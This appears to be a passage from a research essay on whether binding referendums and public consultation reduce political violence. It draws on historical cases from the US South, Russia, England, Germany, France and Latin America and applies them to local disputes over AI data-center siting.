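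For every ten extra percentage points of Black population, the Act added 4.4 points to Black registration and 2.7 points to white registration. The white increase offset about 60 percent of the Black gain, so the gap narrowed by only 1.7 points. White registration jumped just after a county elected its first Black official and kept climbing for at least ten years. It rose mainly in counties that elected commissioners by district, where Black candidates could win. Local newspapers in the most affected counties began using more disparaging language about Black Americans. *Black empowerment and white mobilization*, the final version of the study, also reports that racially conservative candidates gained support in the short run and that local spending important to Black residents grew more slowly.

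This backlash was mostly lawful, and it supports Lacroix more than it contradicts him. If white southerners who opposed the Act were registering, voting and winning local budget fights, some of them had less reason to use violence. It also shows that a peaceful backlash can undo much of what people gain from a new channel for participation.

Two of the results seem to count against Lacroix's findings. Bernini and colleagues found no change in riots and protests in covered counties with large Black populations, whereas Lacroix found that violence fell more in those counties. But riots and protests are large events, and large events did not fall in his data either. The second result is more troubling. Between 2000 and 2018, the FBI recorded more hate crimes by white offenders against Black victims in covered counties where the Black share of the population had been larger in 1960. There was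 no such pattern for white victims, so a general rise in crime does not explain it. Much else happened in those counties over forty years, but Lacroix's data stop in 1970 and can't rule out that resentment returned as violence later.

### Russia's serfs

Reforms meant to prevent unrest have sometimes produced it. In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs, peasants who were bound to a noble's land and owed him labor or payments. Five years earlier he had warned the Moscow nobility that the peasants would eventually abolish serfdom if the state did not. Emancipation gave the serfs legal freedom and some prospect of land, but no vote, so it is direct evidence about whether concessions calm people and only indirect evidence about whether a say in political decisions does.

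Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, coded 3,615 peasant disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871 from a chronicle that Soviet historians compiled. Like Lacroix, they used difference-in-differences, with state peasants as the comparison group. State peasants made up nearly half of all Russian peasants, lived on government land and already had most of the freedoms the serfs were getting.

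In 1861 and 1862, refusals by former serfs to work, pay or accept the terms of emancipation rose by 720 percent compared with the previous decade. Theft and violence roughly quadrupled. Neither kind of unrest changed significantly among state peasants. From 1863 the number of disturbances fell back to about its earlier level, though they were larger and troops were sent to them more often. The army had used more than 80 regiments to restore order, and Finkel and colleagues think repression was probably the main reason for the decline.

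The chronicle is biased because Soviet historians wanted evidence of class struggle and officials reported to the tsar more often between 1858 and 1862 than in other years. The rise was about a fifth smaller when Finkel and colleagues looked only at those years, and it also appeared in a separate archive that relied mainly on the political police.

Of 387 disturbances about liberation, 350 were over its terms. The government let landowners draft the charters that set each village's land and payments because it lacked the staff and land records to do so itself, and many landowners kept the best fields. At first a charter needed the peasants' agreement. Officials later decided that a charter could take effect without it, which turned something like a binding channel into an advisory one while the serfs were using it. Peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the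 start of 1863.

The serfs' hopes made this worse. Many refused to believe that the tsar could have meant such terms, and rumors spread that a second, real emancipation would follow. In a later book, Finkel and Gehlbach describe a promised reform as an implicit contract. People rebel when local officials or landowners with a stake in the old order deliver less than the ruler promised. *The Tocqueville Paradox*, in which they model the same process, finds that when local actors control the reform, a more ambitious promise leads them to deliver more but also makes rebellion more likely.

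The obvious difference between Russia in 1861 and the American South in 1965 is who carried out the reform. Russia left it to the nobles. The United States had tried something similar in the civil rights acts of 1957, 1960 and 1964, which relied on lawsuits against one registrar or state at a time and achieved little against officials determined to resist. The Voting Rights Act bypassed those officials, and when southern politicians tried in the 1970s to weaken Black votes by redrawing districts and changing election rules, the courts mostly stopped them. Two cases can't prove that who carried out the reform explains the opposite results, since the countries differed in almost everything else. But it is a better guess than a difference in national temperament, and it fits the serfs' complaints. Neither reform clearly brought calm in its first two years.

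### Riots that helped win a reform

Giving people a channel for participation may also teach them that threats work. The best evidence that threats can win such a channel comes from England, where hardly anyone could vote in 1830, when farm laborers rose up in the Swing riots. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometers of each of the country's 244 constituencies. They then examined the general election of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on a bill to extend the vote. The Whigs and a few Radicals supported the bill, and nearly all Tories opposed it.

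Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further toward the reformers, allowing for how they had voted in 1830. By the most cautious estimate, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gain between the two elections. To check that riots and support for reform did not simply share a cause, Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect using each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village from which the unrest had spread along the roads. Travel time affected how many riots a constituency saw but had no obvious bearing on its politics, and these estimates were larger. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was mostly held before they began. The reformers won a solid majority in the second election, and the Great Reform Act passed in 1832, after further riots in the towns.

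Aidt, Franck and two other researchers found the same tendency elsewhere. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in a column, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, that credible threats of revolution have led rulers in Europe and Africa to grant democratic reforms before they had to.

The objection is that a concession made under threat could calm the town that makes it but increase the danger in another. In the earlier worked example, the hypothetical man gave violence a 5 percent chance of stopping a project. A more cautious man who puts its drawbacks at 8 values violence at 5 − 8 = −3 and stays home. If he then reads that a town granted a referendum after someone shot at a councilman and raises his estimate to 10 percent, violence is worth +2 to him. He campaigns if his own town has a binding vote, which was worth +17 in the example, but may attack if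 it has none.

History supports only part of this. The people who rioted in 1830 did not get the vote in 1832, though their violence helped win it for others. The Act enfranchised property owners and better-off tenants, which raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. The Whig government put down the riots by force, with the Tories' tacit support. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, also studied how members of Parliament voted on the bill in March 1831, when it passed by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important role, violent unrest in towns had some influence, and rural unrest had none. Neither study examined whether the reform encouraged later violence, and the objection depends on that.

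The Voting Rights Act is a useful contrast, because its immediate trigger was violence against the people who gained from it. On March 7, 1965, police attacked peaceful civil rights marchers leaving Selma, Alabama, and President Johnson announced the bill about a week later. Since the marchers were the victims, nobody could have learned from Selma that bombing works. A government can't always choose when to act, but it can offer every town a vote on the same terms before anyone makes a threat, and prosecute attackers whatever the result. If a council schedules its first referendum the week after a shooting, it is much harder to keep people from concluding that violence works.

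### People who can already vote

Most opponents of AI projects have far more say in government than Black southerners did in 1964 or English laborers did in 1830. They elect the council that approves the data center, the legislature that sets the rules and, in many states, the judges. A referendum on one project adds a vote to the ones they already have, whereas the Act ended an exclusion that had lasted for generations and shaped every part of life. We therefore cannot use the ratio of 0.45 to estimate how much violence a local referendum would prevent.

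Some of the violence that declined in the South also has no counterpart in disputes over data centers. A good deal of it was meant to keep Black people from voting, and it lost its purpose when they voted anyway. Opponents of data centers want to stop construction, and they would still want that if they lost a vote.

The strongest reason to think some of this effect would carry over to AI decisions is that violence by defenders of segregation also fell, at least after 1968, even though they could legally vote before 1965. After the Act, they might lose elections, so registering and campaigning became worth the trouble. Many towns facing a data center resemble the South before the Act in one respect, because residents vote in elections that have little effect on the project. A binding vote on the project could make their participation count for the first time. This argument assumes that segregationists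 replaced violence with voting and campaigning. If fear of federal officials caused the decline instead, it provides no evidence for referendums.

The comparison also holds only for certain kinds of violence. Lacroix's findings concern planned acts by small groups, so they bear on sabotage and arson, which the Soufan Center expects to be the main danger around data centers. They give no reason to expect fewer death threats, and they suggest that a vote would not keep angry meetings from turning violent. The effect was also slow, since Southern violence fell clearly only as a presidential election approached, more than two years after the Act. A township has a few months between the application and the referendum, and people may need longer than that to learn to trust a new procedure.

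Elections also repeat, so a segregationist who lost in 1968 could try again in 1970 and had a reason to stay within the system. A resident who loses a referendum on a data center has no second vote to prepare for and will live beside it for decades. The Act is therefore a better guide to how people behave before a local vote than to what the losers do afterward.

The counter-mobilization probably does carry over, because it needs only two sides and an election. A project's supporters can register and campaign just as its opponents can. If they do, a referendum would bring more people into the dispute on both sides, and the opponents could lose a vote they had demanded.

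A few people affected by data centers more closely resemble those who historically lacked the vote. A family living just across the township line may hear the generators and share the same groundwater, but it has no vote in the township that approves the data center. Immigrants without citizenship may pay the higher electricity bills and have no vote anywhere. A local referendum would give these people no more say than before, and they would have to watch their neighbors decide.

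## Disputes over technology and infrastructure in which the public was consulted

Disputes over a railway station, an airport or a new technology are more comparable to disputes over AI than the American South in 1965 is, because each concerned a single project or technology. Governments in Europe and Latin America have consulted the public in many of these disputes, sometimes through a vote but more often through meetings.

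The cases below are well-known disputes in which a government formally consulted the public and there is a record of what followed. They are a skewed sample. Governments rarely organize a national debate about something uncontroversial, so these disputes are angrier than average, which makes consultation look less effective than it is. But governments also tend to consult when protest is at its peak, and protest usually declines from its peak anyway, which has the opposite effect. Consultations that prevented a dispute are mostly missing because few people write about them.

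### A railway station in Stuttgart

Stuttgart 21 is a project to replace the terminus in Stuttgart, Germany, with an underground through station. Construction began in February 2010, and by that summer the weekly Monday demonstrations against it drew up to 15,000 people. On September 30 the police used water cannon and irritant gas to clear protesters from a park where contractors were about to fell trees. They injured many people, including one man who went blind.

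In *Stuttgart 21*, von Staden (2020) reconstructs the protests from her own observation and interviews with activists. About 2,000 people had pledged civil disobedience, but only 300 joined the largest sit-in on the day police used force against demonstrators. The state government accused demonstrators of throwing stones, but most journalists soon concluded that the police had used too much force. The movement had committed itself to nonviolence, and von Staden found no escalation on its side afterward. Because opponents had committed little violence that a consultation could reduce, the case is mainly evidence about protest, not about whether consultation reduces violence.

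The government first responded with mediation. Heiner Geißler, a veteran politician of the governing Christian Democrats, chaired televised talks between invited supporters and opponents in October and November 2010. Most activists had no way to influence the people speaking for them, and the railway, Deutsche Bahn, already had its building permit. At the end, Geißler endorsed the decision to continue, said that only Deutsche Bahn could stop the project, and proposed improvements that the company was free to ignore.

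Opposition still shrank. Attendance at the Monday demonstrations fell from 14,500 a few days after the talks began to 7,000 at the first one after they ended. Support for the station rose from 26 to 54 percent in polls, but 20 of those 28 points came as soon as the two sides agreed to talk, so the arguments in the talks can explain at most the other eight. A separate survey by the University of Koblenz-Landau found that the talks had not changed people's opinions, but that the better people understood the other side's arguments, the less angry they were at that side and at the politicians involved. This is what procedural fairness theory would predict, and it happened even though the talks were only advisory.

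In March 2011, shortly after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, voters in the state of Baden-Württemberg ended 58 years of conservative dominance. The new head of government, the Green politician Winfried Kretschmann, opposed the Stuttgart station project, but his coalition partners supported it. That November, his government held a referendum on whether the state should withdraw its €824 million in funding. Withdrawal required a majority of the votes cast and the support of a third of eligible voters, about 2.55 million people. Since 3.69 million people voted, opponents of the station needed 69 percent of the vote. They got 41 percent, and they also lost in Stuttgart itself, by 47 to 53 percent.

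The referendum bound the state but not Deutsche Bahn, which had announced that it would build the project regardless of the result. The association Mehr Demokratie estimated that the project's supporters spent €2.3 million on the campaign and its opponents no more than €500,000. Stuttgart's mayor also sent 370,000 voters a letter, at the city's expense, warning of €1.5 billion in damages if the state pulled out.

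Despite all this, most opponents stopped demonstrating. The day after the vote, 2,750 people came to the Monday demonstration, and two weeks later the police counted 800. Kretschmann accepted the result. The Greens in the protest alliance said they would no longer clearly oppose the state government, and the alliance's spokeswoman, from a large environmental group, resigned. However, the sit-down blockade at the building site kept about 140 participants throughout. That number equaled 5 percent of the Monday crowd the day after the vote and about 18 percent two weeks later, so the most committed opponents stayed after the moderates left.

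The dispute shrank but did not end. *Referendum 'Stuttgart 21'*, a project of the Mannheim social research center MZES that surveyed the same voters until 2015, reports that the debate did not subside after the referendum. Swissinfo's *How decades of debate over Stuttgart's train station boosted local democracy* reports that about 1,000 people were still marching every Monday in 2026, with the station unfinished.

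The referendum is unlikely to have caused most of the decline, because the crowds had already shrunk by half a year before the vote. By then the first trees had been cut down, and many opponents had put their hopes in a Green election victory. The referendum probably sped up the decline by giving the movement's more moderate leaders a reason to stop.

### An airport near Nantes

For some 50 years, people resisted the French government's plan for an airport at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, about 20 kilometers from Nantes. Opponents moved onto the land and built homes there, and in 2012 the police tried and failed to evict them.

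On June 26, 2016, the government asked the nearly one million voters of the surrounding department, Loire-Atlantique, whether to go ahead with the airport, and about 55 percent of those who voted said yes. Lindgaard reported in *Why local airport referendum matters for all of France* that the vote was legally only advisory, but that the government said it would respect the result. Urban Transformations' *Follow the Protest* says the vote's legitimacy as a referendum is open to question, and some opponents thought it had been rigged from the start. CéDpa's *Une consultation démocratique* (2017), a booklet by elected officials who doubted the need for the airport, lists the vote's alleged biases and asks whether opponents should have taken part or boycotted it.

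The occupation continued, and in January 2018 the government abandoned the airport and told the hundreds of people living on the site to leave by the end of March or face eviction. The activist interviewed in DW's *We will continue to live here* (2018) did not intend to leave. Police moved in that April and fought with the occupiers while demolishing some of their homes. Abandoning the airport did not prevent the violence, because a dispute over the land itself had replaced the original grievance.

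### Why one dispute calmed

Both votes favored building, and many opponents in both places thought the vote was unfair. Perceived unfairness therefore can't explain why most opponents in Stuttgart went home while the occupiers near Nantes stayed, but three other differences might.

One difference between the Stuttgart and Nantes disputes is that the losing side near Nantes could still block the project. In Stuttgart the railway controlled the building site, and 140 people at the gate could not stop construction. Near Nantes the opponents occupied the land and had already held it once against the police. They therefore had good reason to think that breaking the law could work, and they were proved right when the government dropped the airport.

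Another difference is who called the vote. Kretschmann was on the losing side and told his supporters to accept the result. The French government wanted the airport, so opponents heard its appeals to democracy from an adversary. In its booklet, CéDpa complains that the airport's supporters regularly used the result as a "democratic" argument against opponents.

The movements also wanted different things. Von Staden describes a protest that was designed to attract middle-class citizens and whose leaders trusted in good arguments and a political party. For people living at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, accepting the vote meant losing their homes.

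The occupation seems the most important of the three, because it decided whether the government could build at all. Two cases can't settle this, but the French outcome is troubling for anyone who hopes that voting will replace force. The majority that voted for the airport lost to a minority that refused to move, which could lead people to conclude that occupying land works better than winning a vote.

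Timing may matter too. Swissinfo reports that the mayor of Rottweil, a town south of Stuttgart, discussed the purpose, location and design of a large prison with residents for years before nearly 60 percent of voters approved it. This account comes from the former mayor, and nobody knows how much protest the prison would have met without those discussions. But Rottweil's residents were consulted while they could still change the design, whereas Stuttgart's opponents voted after construction had started.

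### Two national debates about new technologies

A station is built in one place, but genetically modified (GM) crops and nanotechnology, which uses materials engineered at the scale of molecules, can be used anywhere. In that respect they resemble AI models more than data centers.

In 2002 and 2003, Britain held "GM Nation?", a public debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially, with meetings open to anyone. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) calls it an unprecedented experiment for the country. The government pledged to take lay views into account alongside expert advice, which left it free to decide either way. Researchers then interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people, and 79 percent wanted organizations separate from government to regulate GM food (Ipsos, *GM Food*). Most people in the same survey thought such debates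 useful for other new technologies (Pidgeon, 2004).

The debate's effect on protest is much harder to determine. Activists had been destroying test crops since the late 1990s. In 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle, although the mood of the meetings had been against it, and the manufacturer withdrew it within weeks. That left no commercial GM crops to attack. If attacks declined, the lack of commercial crops could explain it as well as the debate could, and no study has separated the two effects.

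France's debate on nanotechnology went badly from the start. An independent commission for public debates ran it from October 15, 2009 to February 23, 2010, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 79816*. Seven ministries had commissioned the debate. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Espoirs et malheurs de la démocratie sanitaire* reports that 3,216 people came to the meetings, although the organizers had expected 10,000 to 15,000.

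Chemistry World's *Protestors have caused the public to be banned from nanotechnology debates* describes a meeting in France's public debate on nanotechnology at which protesters clapped, whistled and threw paper balls for more than half an hour, until the organizers moved to a private room and broadcast the discussion online. The session at Orsay took place without an audience because someone had vandalized the room, according to CosmeticsDesign's *France's public nano-debate suffers from continued protests* (2010). A member of the Assemblée nationale complained that extremists had also prevented dialogue in Grenoble and Lille. Nine other meetings went ahead. Throwing paper balls is protest, but vandalizing a room is minor political violence, and preventing a public body from holding its meetings is destabilizing backlash.

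French press reports blamed many of the disruptions on Pièces et Main d'Œuvre, a group from Grenoble that said the government had already made the important decisions. This claim had some basis, since public bodies had put €193 million into Minatec, a nanotechnology research complex in Grenoble, between 2002 and 2005, with no public debate before the main decisions. The group also rejected the organizers' question of how to develop and regulate nanotechnology, because it did not want the technology at all.

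The disruption would therefore not have occurred without the debate, but this doesn't mean the debate made people angrier. The group had campaigned since at least 2004, and the meetings gave it a public place to protest. The experiments on disappointed voice are little help here, because these protesters never expected anyone to listen.

### The Grand Débat after the yellow vests

The yellow vest protests began in France in November 2018 over a fuel tax and soon included riots. President Emmanuel Macron responded with the Grand Débat National, a two-month consultation on taxes, the environment, public services and democracy. Thillaye (2019) counts almost two million online contributions, 10,000 local meetings and 16,000 books of residents' complaints. Keller (2019), in *Der Grand Débat National in Frankreich*, puts the number of participants at about 1.5 million.

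The Great National Debate did not bind Macron, who announced his conclusions on April 25, 2019. Democracy International notes that the government organized the debate at record speed to calm an enraged public, and questions how inclusive it was. More than 500,000 people used the online platform, but Monnery et al. (2023), in *Is participatory democracy in line with social protest*, point out that little was known about who they were. This matters for violence because, if the contributors were calm to begin with, their participation would not show how the debate affected the few thousand people who fought the police.

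Support for the protesters fell from nearly 75 percent in November 2018 to about 40 percent by October 2019, according to The Washington Times (2019). Thillaye thinks the debate seemed to put Macron's presidency back on track, but the crowds had shrunk before it opened. The interior ministry counted about 280,000 people on the first Saturday of protest, November 17, and about 84,000 on the last Saturday before the debate. By then the government had also dropped the fuel tax rise and promised billions of euros for low earners and pensioners. On March 16, the day after the public part of the debate closed, rioters looted and burned shops and a famous restaurant on the Champs-Élysées.

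The debate may have reduced public support for the movement without influencing its violent members. It may also have added nothing to the effects of fatigue and money. Thillaye adds that before Macron became president, his campaign had gone door to door asking people about their problems. The answers revealed the same complaints that later set off the protests, and many protesters had voted for him.

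### Indigenous communities and mining in Latin America

Latin America has more cases, and some research there compares places with and without consultation. Convention 169, a 1989 treaty of the International Labour Organization, requires governments to consult indigenous peoples before approving projects that could affect their land. In June 2009 a conflict over oil development in the Peruvian Amazon led to clashes that killed 23 police officers and at least 10 civilians. Peru passed a law on prior consultation two years later.

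In *Participation on the Edge*, Zaremberg and Torres Wong explain that people want different things from these consultations. Some environmentalists hope to stop projects, some advocates of indigenous rights want to negotiate money for communities, and governments and companies want less violence and more stable conditions. The study compares mining, oil and gas projects in Bolivia, Peru and Mexico, with and without consultation, to see whether consultation stopped extraction, shared out its profits or reduced state repression. In many cases it did not do all three. A consultation can therefore succeed for a government while failing the people it was meant to protect, so a finding that "consultation works" is hard to interpret unless it specifies whose goals were met.

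Most of this research concerns violence by the authorities. In Guatemala, towns around the Escobal silver mine held their own referendums, and more than 95 percent of voters opposed the mine. Opponents still faced systematic violence, including from state forces. Kreitmeir (2024), in *The political economy of socioenvironmental conflict*, found that police in Peru used more excessive force against protesters where rising world prices made the local minerals more valuable. Changes in the protesters' behavior did not explain the increase. If the value of the minerals drives part of the violence, consulting local residents will not remove that part.

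Bornschier and Vogt (2024), in *The Politics of Extractivism*, offer the closest thing to a statistical test. They collected data on mining and protest in Bolivia, Peru and Ecuador from 2002 to 2013 and analyzed the start and duration of protests separately. More mining made protests more likely to start, but protests were shorter where regional governments had both the power to make policy and an electoral reason to use it. They think these governments calm people with "policy side payments", which are benefits unrelated to mining, such as better policy on another issue voters care about.

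That supports the view that responsive institutions shorten conflict, though they don't seem to prevent it. Bornschier and Vogt studied elected governments and protest, not consultations and violence. A side payment is also a substantive concession, so their result may come more from removing grievances than from people feeling heard.

*What procedures matter to social acceptance of mining* (2024) isolates the effect of procedure better. It describes a conjoint experiment in Peru, in which people judged invented projects whose features varied at random. People were more likely to accept a mine if the company listened to local opinions and respected them, whatever benefits it promised. A prior consultation that included a vote raised acceptance somewhat compared with no consultation or one without a vote. This is the only direct comparison here between consultations with and without a vote,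 but the respondents were judging hypothetical mines rather than reacting to a real one nearby.

Simple trends are less useful for judging the effect of consultation. *Private conflict regulation and the influence of peasant communities over natural resources* (2016) cites official counts of conflicts in Peru that rose from 2 in 2004 to 133 in 2014, a period that includes three years under the consultation law. The law didn't end conflict, but the low starting count probably reflects how new the counting was as much as how little conflict there was, and nobody knows how many conflicts there would have been without the law.

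Researchers who studied the consultations closely mostly blame their design. Schilling-Vacaflor and Flemmer (2015), in *Conflict transformation through prior consultation*, argue that consultation in Peru will not transform conflicts unless power is more balanced and the agreements are binding. Gamu and Soendergaard (2023), in *Governance capture and socio-environmental conflict*, think mining interests have captured the process in Brazil and Peru, which leaves some groups little choice but risky protest. Jaskoski (2024), in *Prior consultation in Latin American extractives*, shows officials defining a project's impact so narrowly that nearby communities don't qualify for consultation, and finds that avoiding consultation sometimes provokes more activism. Some communities refuse to be consulted.

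These problems also occur in rich democracies. *Civic Power in Mining Conflicts* (Marin and Palazzo, 2025) uses worldwide news reports to identify 36,017 conflict events over mining between 2015 and 2022, many of them in countries such as Australia, Canada and the United States. It also identifies 63,867 cooperative events, but only about 21 percent of these involved a serious commitment, such as a binding agreement or a major policy reform. Serious cooperation was rarer where conflict was already highly polarized. The paper concludes that participation has to come early. The pattern fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if some companies never intended to cooperate and their refusal polarized the dispute.

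### Binding and advisory channels compared

| Case | Who could take part | What was still open | Did the result bind anyone? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart mediation, 2010 | Invited representatives | Improvements to an approved project | No | Crowds halved, support for the project rose |
| Stuttgart referendum, 2011 | All voters in the state | The state's funding | The state, but not the railway | Protest shrank but continued |
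| Nantes airport vote, 2016 | Voters in one department | The whole project | Not legally, though the government promised to comply | Occupation continued, project cancelled, clashes at the eviction |
| Rottweil prison vote | Voters in the town | Location and design, then approval | Yes | Voters approved the prison |
| GM Nation?, 2002–03 | Anyone who came | Commercial growing | No | Effect unknown, no crops on the market |
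| French nanotechnology debate, 2009–10 | Anyone who came | Regulation, after major investments | No | Protesters stopped some meetings |
| Grand Débat, 2019 | Anyone | Policy in four broad areas | No | Protest kept falling, with a riot at the end |
| Prior consultation in Latin America | Indigenous communities that officials count as affected | Varies | Often not | Mixed |

The table doesn't show binding channels clearly outperforming advisory ones. Stuttgart allows the fairest comparison, because the same movement went through both. Its crowds fell from 14,500 to 7,000 in about six weeks during an advisory mediation in autumn 2010. After the referendum they fell faster, by about 70 percent in two weeks, but from only 2,750 people, and the last count came from the police alone. The vote may have had the stronger effect on the remaining protesters, but the decline during the mediation suggests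 that a dispute can calm without a binding vote.

A binding vote does seem to give a dispute an end date. After the referendum, the Greens could tell their supporters that the matter was decided, and von Staden's interviewees describe many fellow activists giving up. The movement's leaders had promised to keep protesting after the mediation, and they did so for another year. An advisory exercise can't settle a dispute this way, because the losers can always say the government should decide differently.

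The question put to a vote matters, as does whether the result is binding. The votes in Stuttgart and Rottweil both bound a government, but only Rottweil's covered the question in dispute. Voters there could refuse a prison, while Stuttgart's could withdraw money from a project that would have gone ahead anyway.

All three votes came out in favor of building, so none of them shows how a developer, a workforce or a group of landowners behaves after losing a binding vote. The closest case is Nantes, where the airport's supporters won the vote but lost when the government later changed its mind. The cases also provide little evidence about deadly violence by opponents. In Stuttgart, for example, nobody was plotting an attack that a vote could have stopped.

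### The objection that consultation absorbs opponents

Pièces et Main d'Œuvre opposed the nanotechnology debate for a reason that applies to other consultations too. Its statement *Debat bunker* (2009) quotes a motto it attributes to staff at France Telecom, "Faire participer, c'est faire accepter" (getting people to take part means getting them to accept). On this view, consultation reduces protest by tiring opponents out, dividing them, and giving the decision legitimacy it didn't earn.

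The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams in the American South from 1933 and presented itself as working with the grass roots. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he called its method *co-optation*, in which an organization brings potential opponents into its decision-making to protect itself. In formal co-optation, people receive the appearance of power and share the blame for decisions, as when local committees carry out a program that others designed. In informal co-optation, the organization gives some actual control to a group strong enough to threaten it.

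Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward extended the argument in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), which examined American movements of the unemployed, industrial workers, Black southerners and welfare recipients. They argued that poor people win concessions by disruption, through strikes, riots and refusals, because they have little else to bargain with. Governments then draw the movements' leaders into committees and elections, and organizers often help divert energy from disruption by building formal membership groups. The concessions tend to shrink once the disruption stops.

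Stuttgart fits much of this. Von Staden thinks the mediation and the referendum both served to secure the existing order, and that activists legitimized the mediation by accepting its terms. One activist told her the flaw in each step was that someone else would decide the matter for them. People who placed all their hopes in the talks, the election and the vote were disappointed each time. But most of them went home, and von Staden describes no turn to violence. Absorbing opposition this way would count as a success, though an ugly one, for someone concerned only with violence.

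The French protesters disrupted the nanotechnology meetings because they expected to be absorbed. Once people recognize consultation as a way to pacify them, it becomes a target, and each sham consultation makes the next honest offer harder to believe. Governments that use consultation to exhaust opponents may therefore calm one dispute but worsen a later one. No study has tested this by following the same people from one consultation to the next.

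But channels with real power also change outcomes, and Selznick's own case supports this. The TVA brought in a strong potential opponent, the region's agricultural establishment, which included the Farm Bureau and the state colleges of agriculture. This group steered the agency's farm program toward better-off farmers and turned the TVA against other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer ones. The poorer farmers, who had no power to threaten anyone, got much less.

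A channel for public participation should therefore be judged by whether it ever leads decision-makers to do something they would not otherwise have done. The regional governments in Bornschier and Vogt's study meet this standard because they shortened protests by making concessions. The Stuttgart mediation barely meets it, since Deutsche Bahn was free to ignore the proposed improvements. A township that holds hearings on data centers but has never changed a permit afterward would not meet it, even if residents said the board listened politely.

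Opponents still have to decide whether to take part in consultation. Torres Wong, in a later book, finds that social mobilization stops extraction on fragile indigenous lands more effectively than prior consultation does. But in *The right to decide*, Vela Almeida, Gonzalez and colleagues find that mobilization, lawsuits and blockades in Mexico, Ecuador and Peru shape decisions only temporarily. These findings suggest that protesters need a rule or a vote to keep what they win, and that officials rarely offer one until protest has made the project difficult to build.

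## Public input into where data centers are built

Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the data center questions on American ballots in November 2026, according to Mahoney (2026), *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. They wanted a binding vote, mostly on land use. But a data center also depends on other decisions, and developers usually settle some of those before residents know the project exists.

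### How a data center gets approved

No single American agency approves a data center. The order of steps varies by state, but a project typically starts when the developer finds a large site near high-voltage power lines and signs contracts with the owners, who are often farmers. The AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Rezoning Processes That Transform Agricultural Districts into Data Center Developments* describes companies buying farmland intending to have it rezoned for industry. These sales are private, so the public has no part in them.

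The developer then talks to local officials, often after asking them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with data center projects had signed one. Companies use these agreements to keep land prices down and hide their plans from competitors, but the agreements also stop officials from answering residents' questions. When Saline Township settled with the developer Related Digital in October 2025, the company still described the future user only as a "large American publicly-traded technology company", Inside Climate News reported.

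Most residents first hear of a project when it needs rezoning. The local government publishes a notice, the planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the elected board or council votes. In a Michigan township, opponents can then put the decision on the ballot if, within 30 days, they collect signatures equal to 15 percent of the local vote for governor in the last election. If the land is already zoned for industry, the developer may need only site plan approval. Officials check site plans against written standards, which leaves little room for public opinion.

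Officials then set the tax terms. State legislatures exempt servers from sales tax, and local boards reduce property tax, usually after another public meeting. Voters seldom get to decide. When residents of Independence, Missouri, petitioned for a vote on tax incentives for a data center in March 2026, the city said its charter did not allow one, and a judge agreed, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

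Finally, the project needs electricity and environmental permits. The utility asks a state commission to approve a special contract. The public can comment, but only formal parties, usually with lawyers, can question witnesses. Michigan's commission approved the contracts for Saline in December 2025 without the full hearing that the attorney general wanted. The following April, the utility, DTE, offered to freeze its rates for two years if the data center opened on time, and the attorney general called the offer a "ransom note", Planet Detroit reported. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged well permits for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI, arguing that the state had ignored its public notice rules, according to PBS News.

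| Step | Who decides | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Developer and landowners | Nothing |
| Confidentiality agreement | Developer and officials | Nothing, and they may not know of it |
| Rezoning | Elected board, on a commission's advice | Speak at a hearing, and in some states force a referendum |
| Tax terms | Legislature and local board | Speak at a meeting, rarely vote |
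| Power contract | State utility commission | Comment, or join the case as a party |
| Environmental permits | State agencies | Comment, and sometimes appeal |

Residents' input is usually binding only at the rezoning stage, after the early deals are done. Local governments keep some smaller powers. For example, in spring 2026, Lyon Township, Michigan, unanimously blocked drainage easements for a proposed 1.8-million-square-foot data center (Planet Detroit, 2026).

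### Who speaks at hearings

People who speak at planning meetings are not representative of their towns. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Glick and Palmer, 2019) used meeting minutes and voter records to study people who commented on housing projects at planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston. The commenters were older and more often male than other voters, and had lived in town longer. About 73 percent owned their homes, compared with about 46 percent of voters. About 63 percent opposed the project they commented on, and 15 percent supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, most voters in those same towns chose to keep a state law that makes affordable housing easier to build.

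Developers make a similar argument about data centers. In October 2026 Gary Dorris, whose company had proposed one in Delhi Township, Michigan, said that the outcry against it might not be representative (Ellis 2026, *Data center plans unclear after Delhi Township meeting goes against proposal*). Ballots the following week partly tested that argument. Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters chose the side against data centers, so on this issue speakers at public meetings and voters mostly agreed. However, towns that hold such votes are probably angrier than average. In a Maine town that had lost hundreds of jobs when its paper mill closed, nobody spoke for or against a data center on the site, and local authorities approved it unanimously, according to MultiState, which tracks state and local legislation.

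If the people who speak at hearings on data centers are like those who speak at hearings on housing, they are mostly older, longtime homeowners. Hearings would then have another weakness as a way to prevent violence, because few of the politically engaged young people who accept political violence are likely to spend a weekday evening waiting to speak for three minutes. Voting takes less effort, but young adults are also less likely to vote in local elections.

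### Paying the host town

A *community benefit agreement* is a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or limits on noise and water use to the community that hosts its project. Saline Township got similar terms through its court settlement. Related Digital agreed to one-time payments of $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community investment, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Inside Climate News reports that the company would also pay at least $1.6 million a year to the township and $8 million a year to local schools, build on only 250 of the 575 acres, and restore the land if the data center closed. The one-time payments equal about $6,150 for each of the township's 2,277 residents, or 0.2 percent of the $7 billion the project was then expected to cost.

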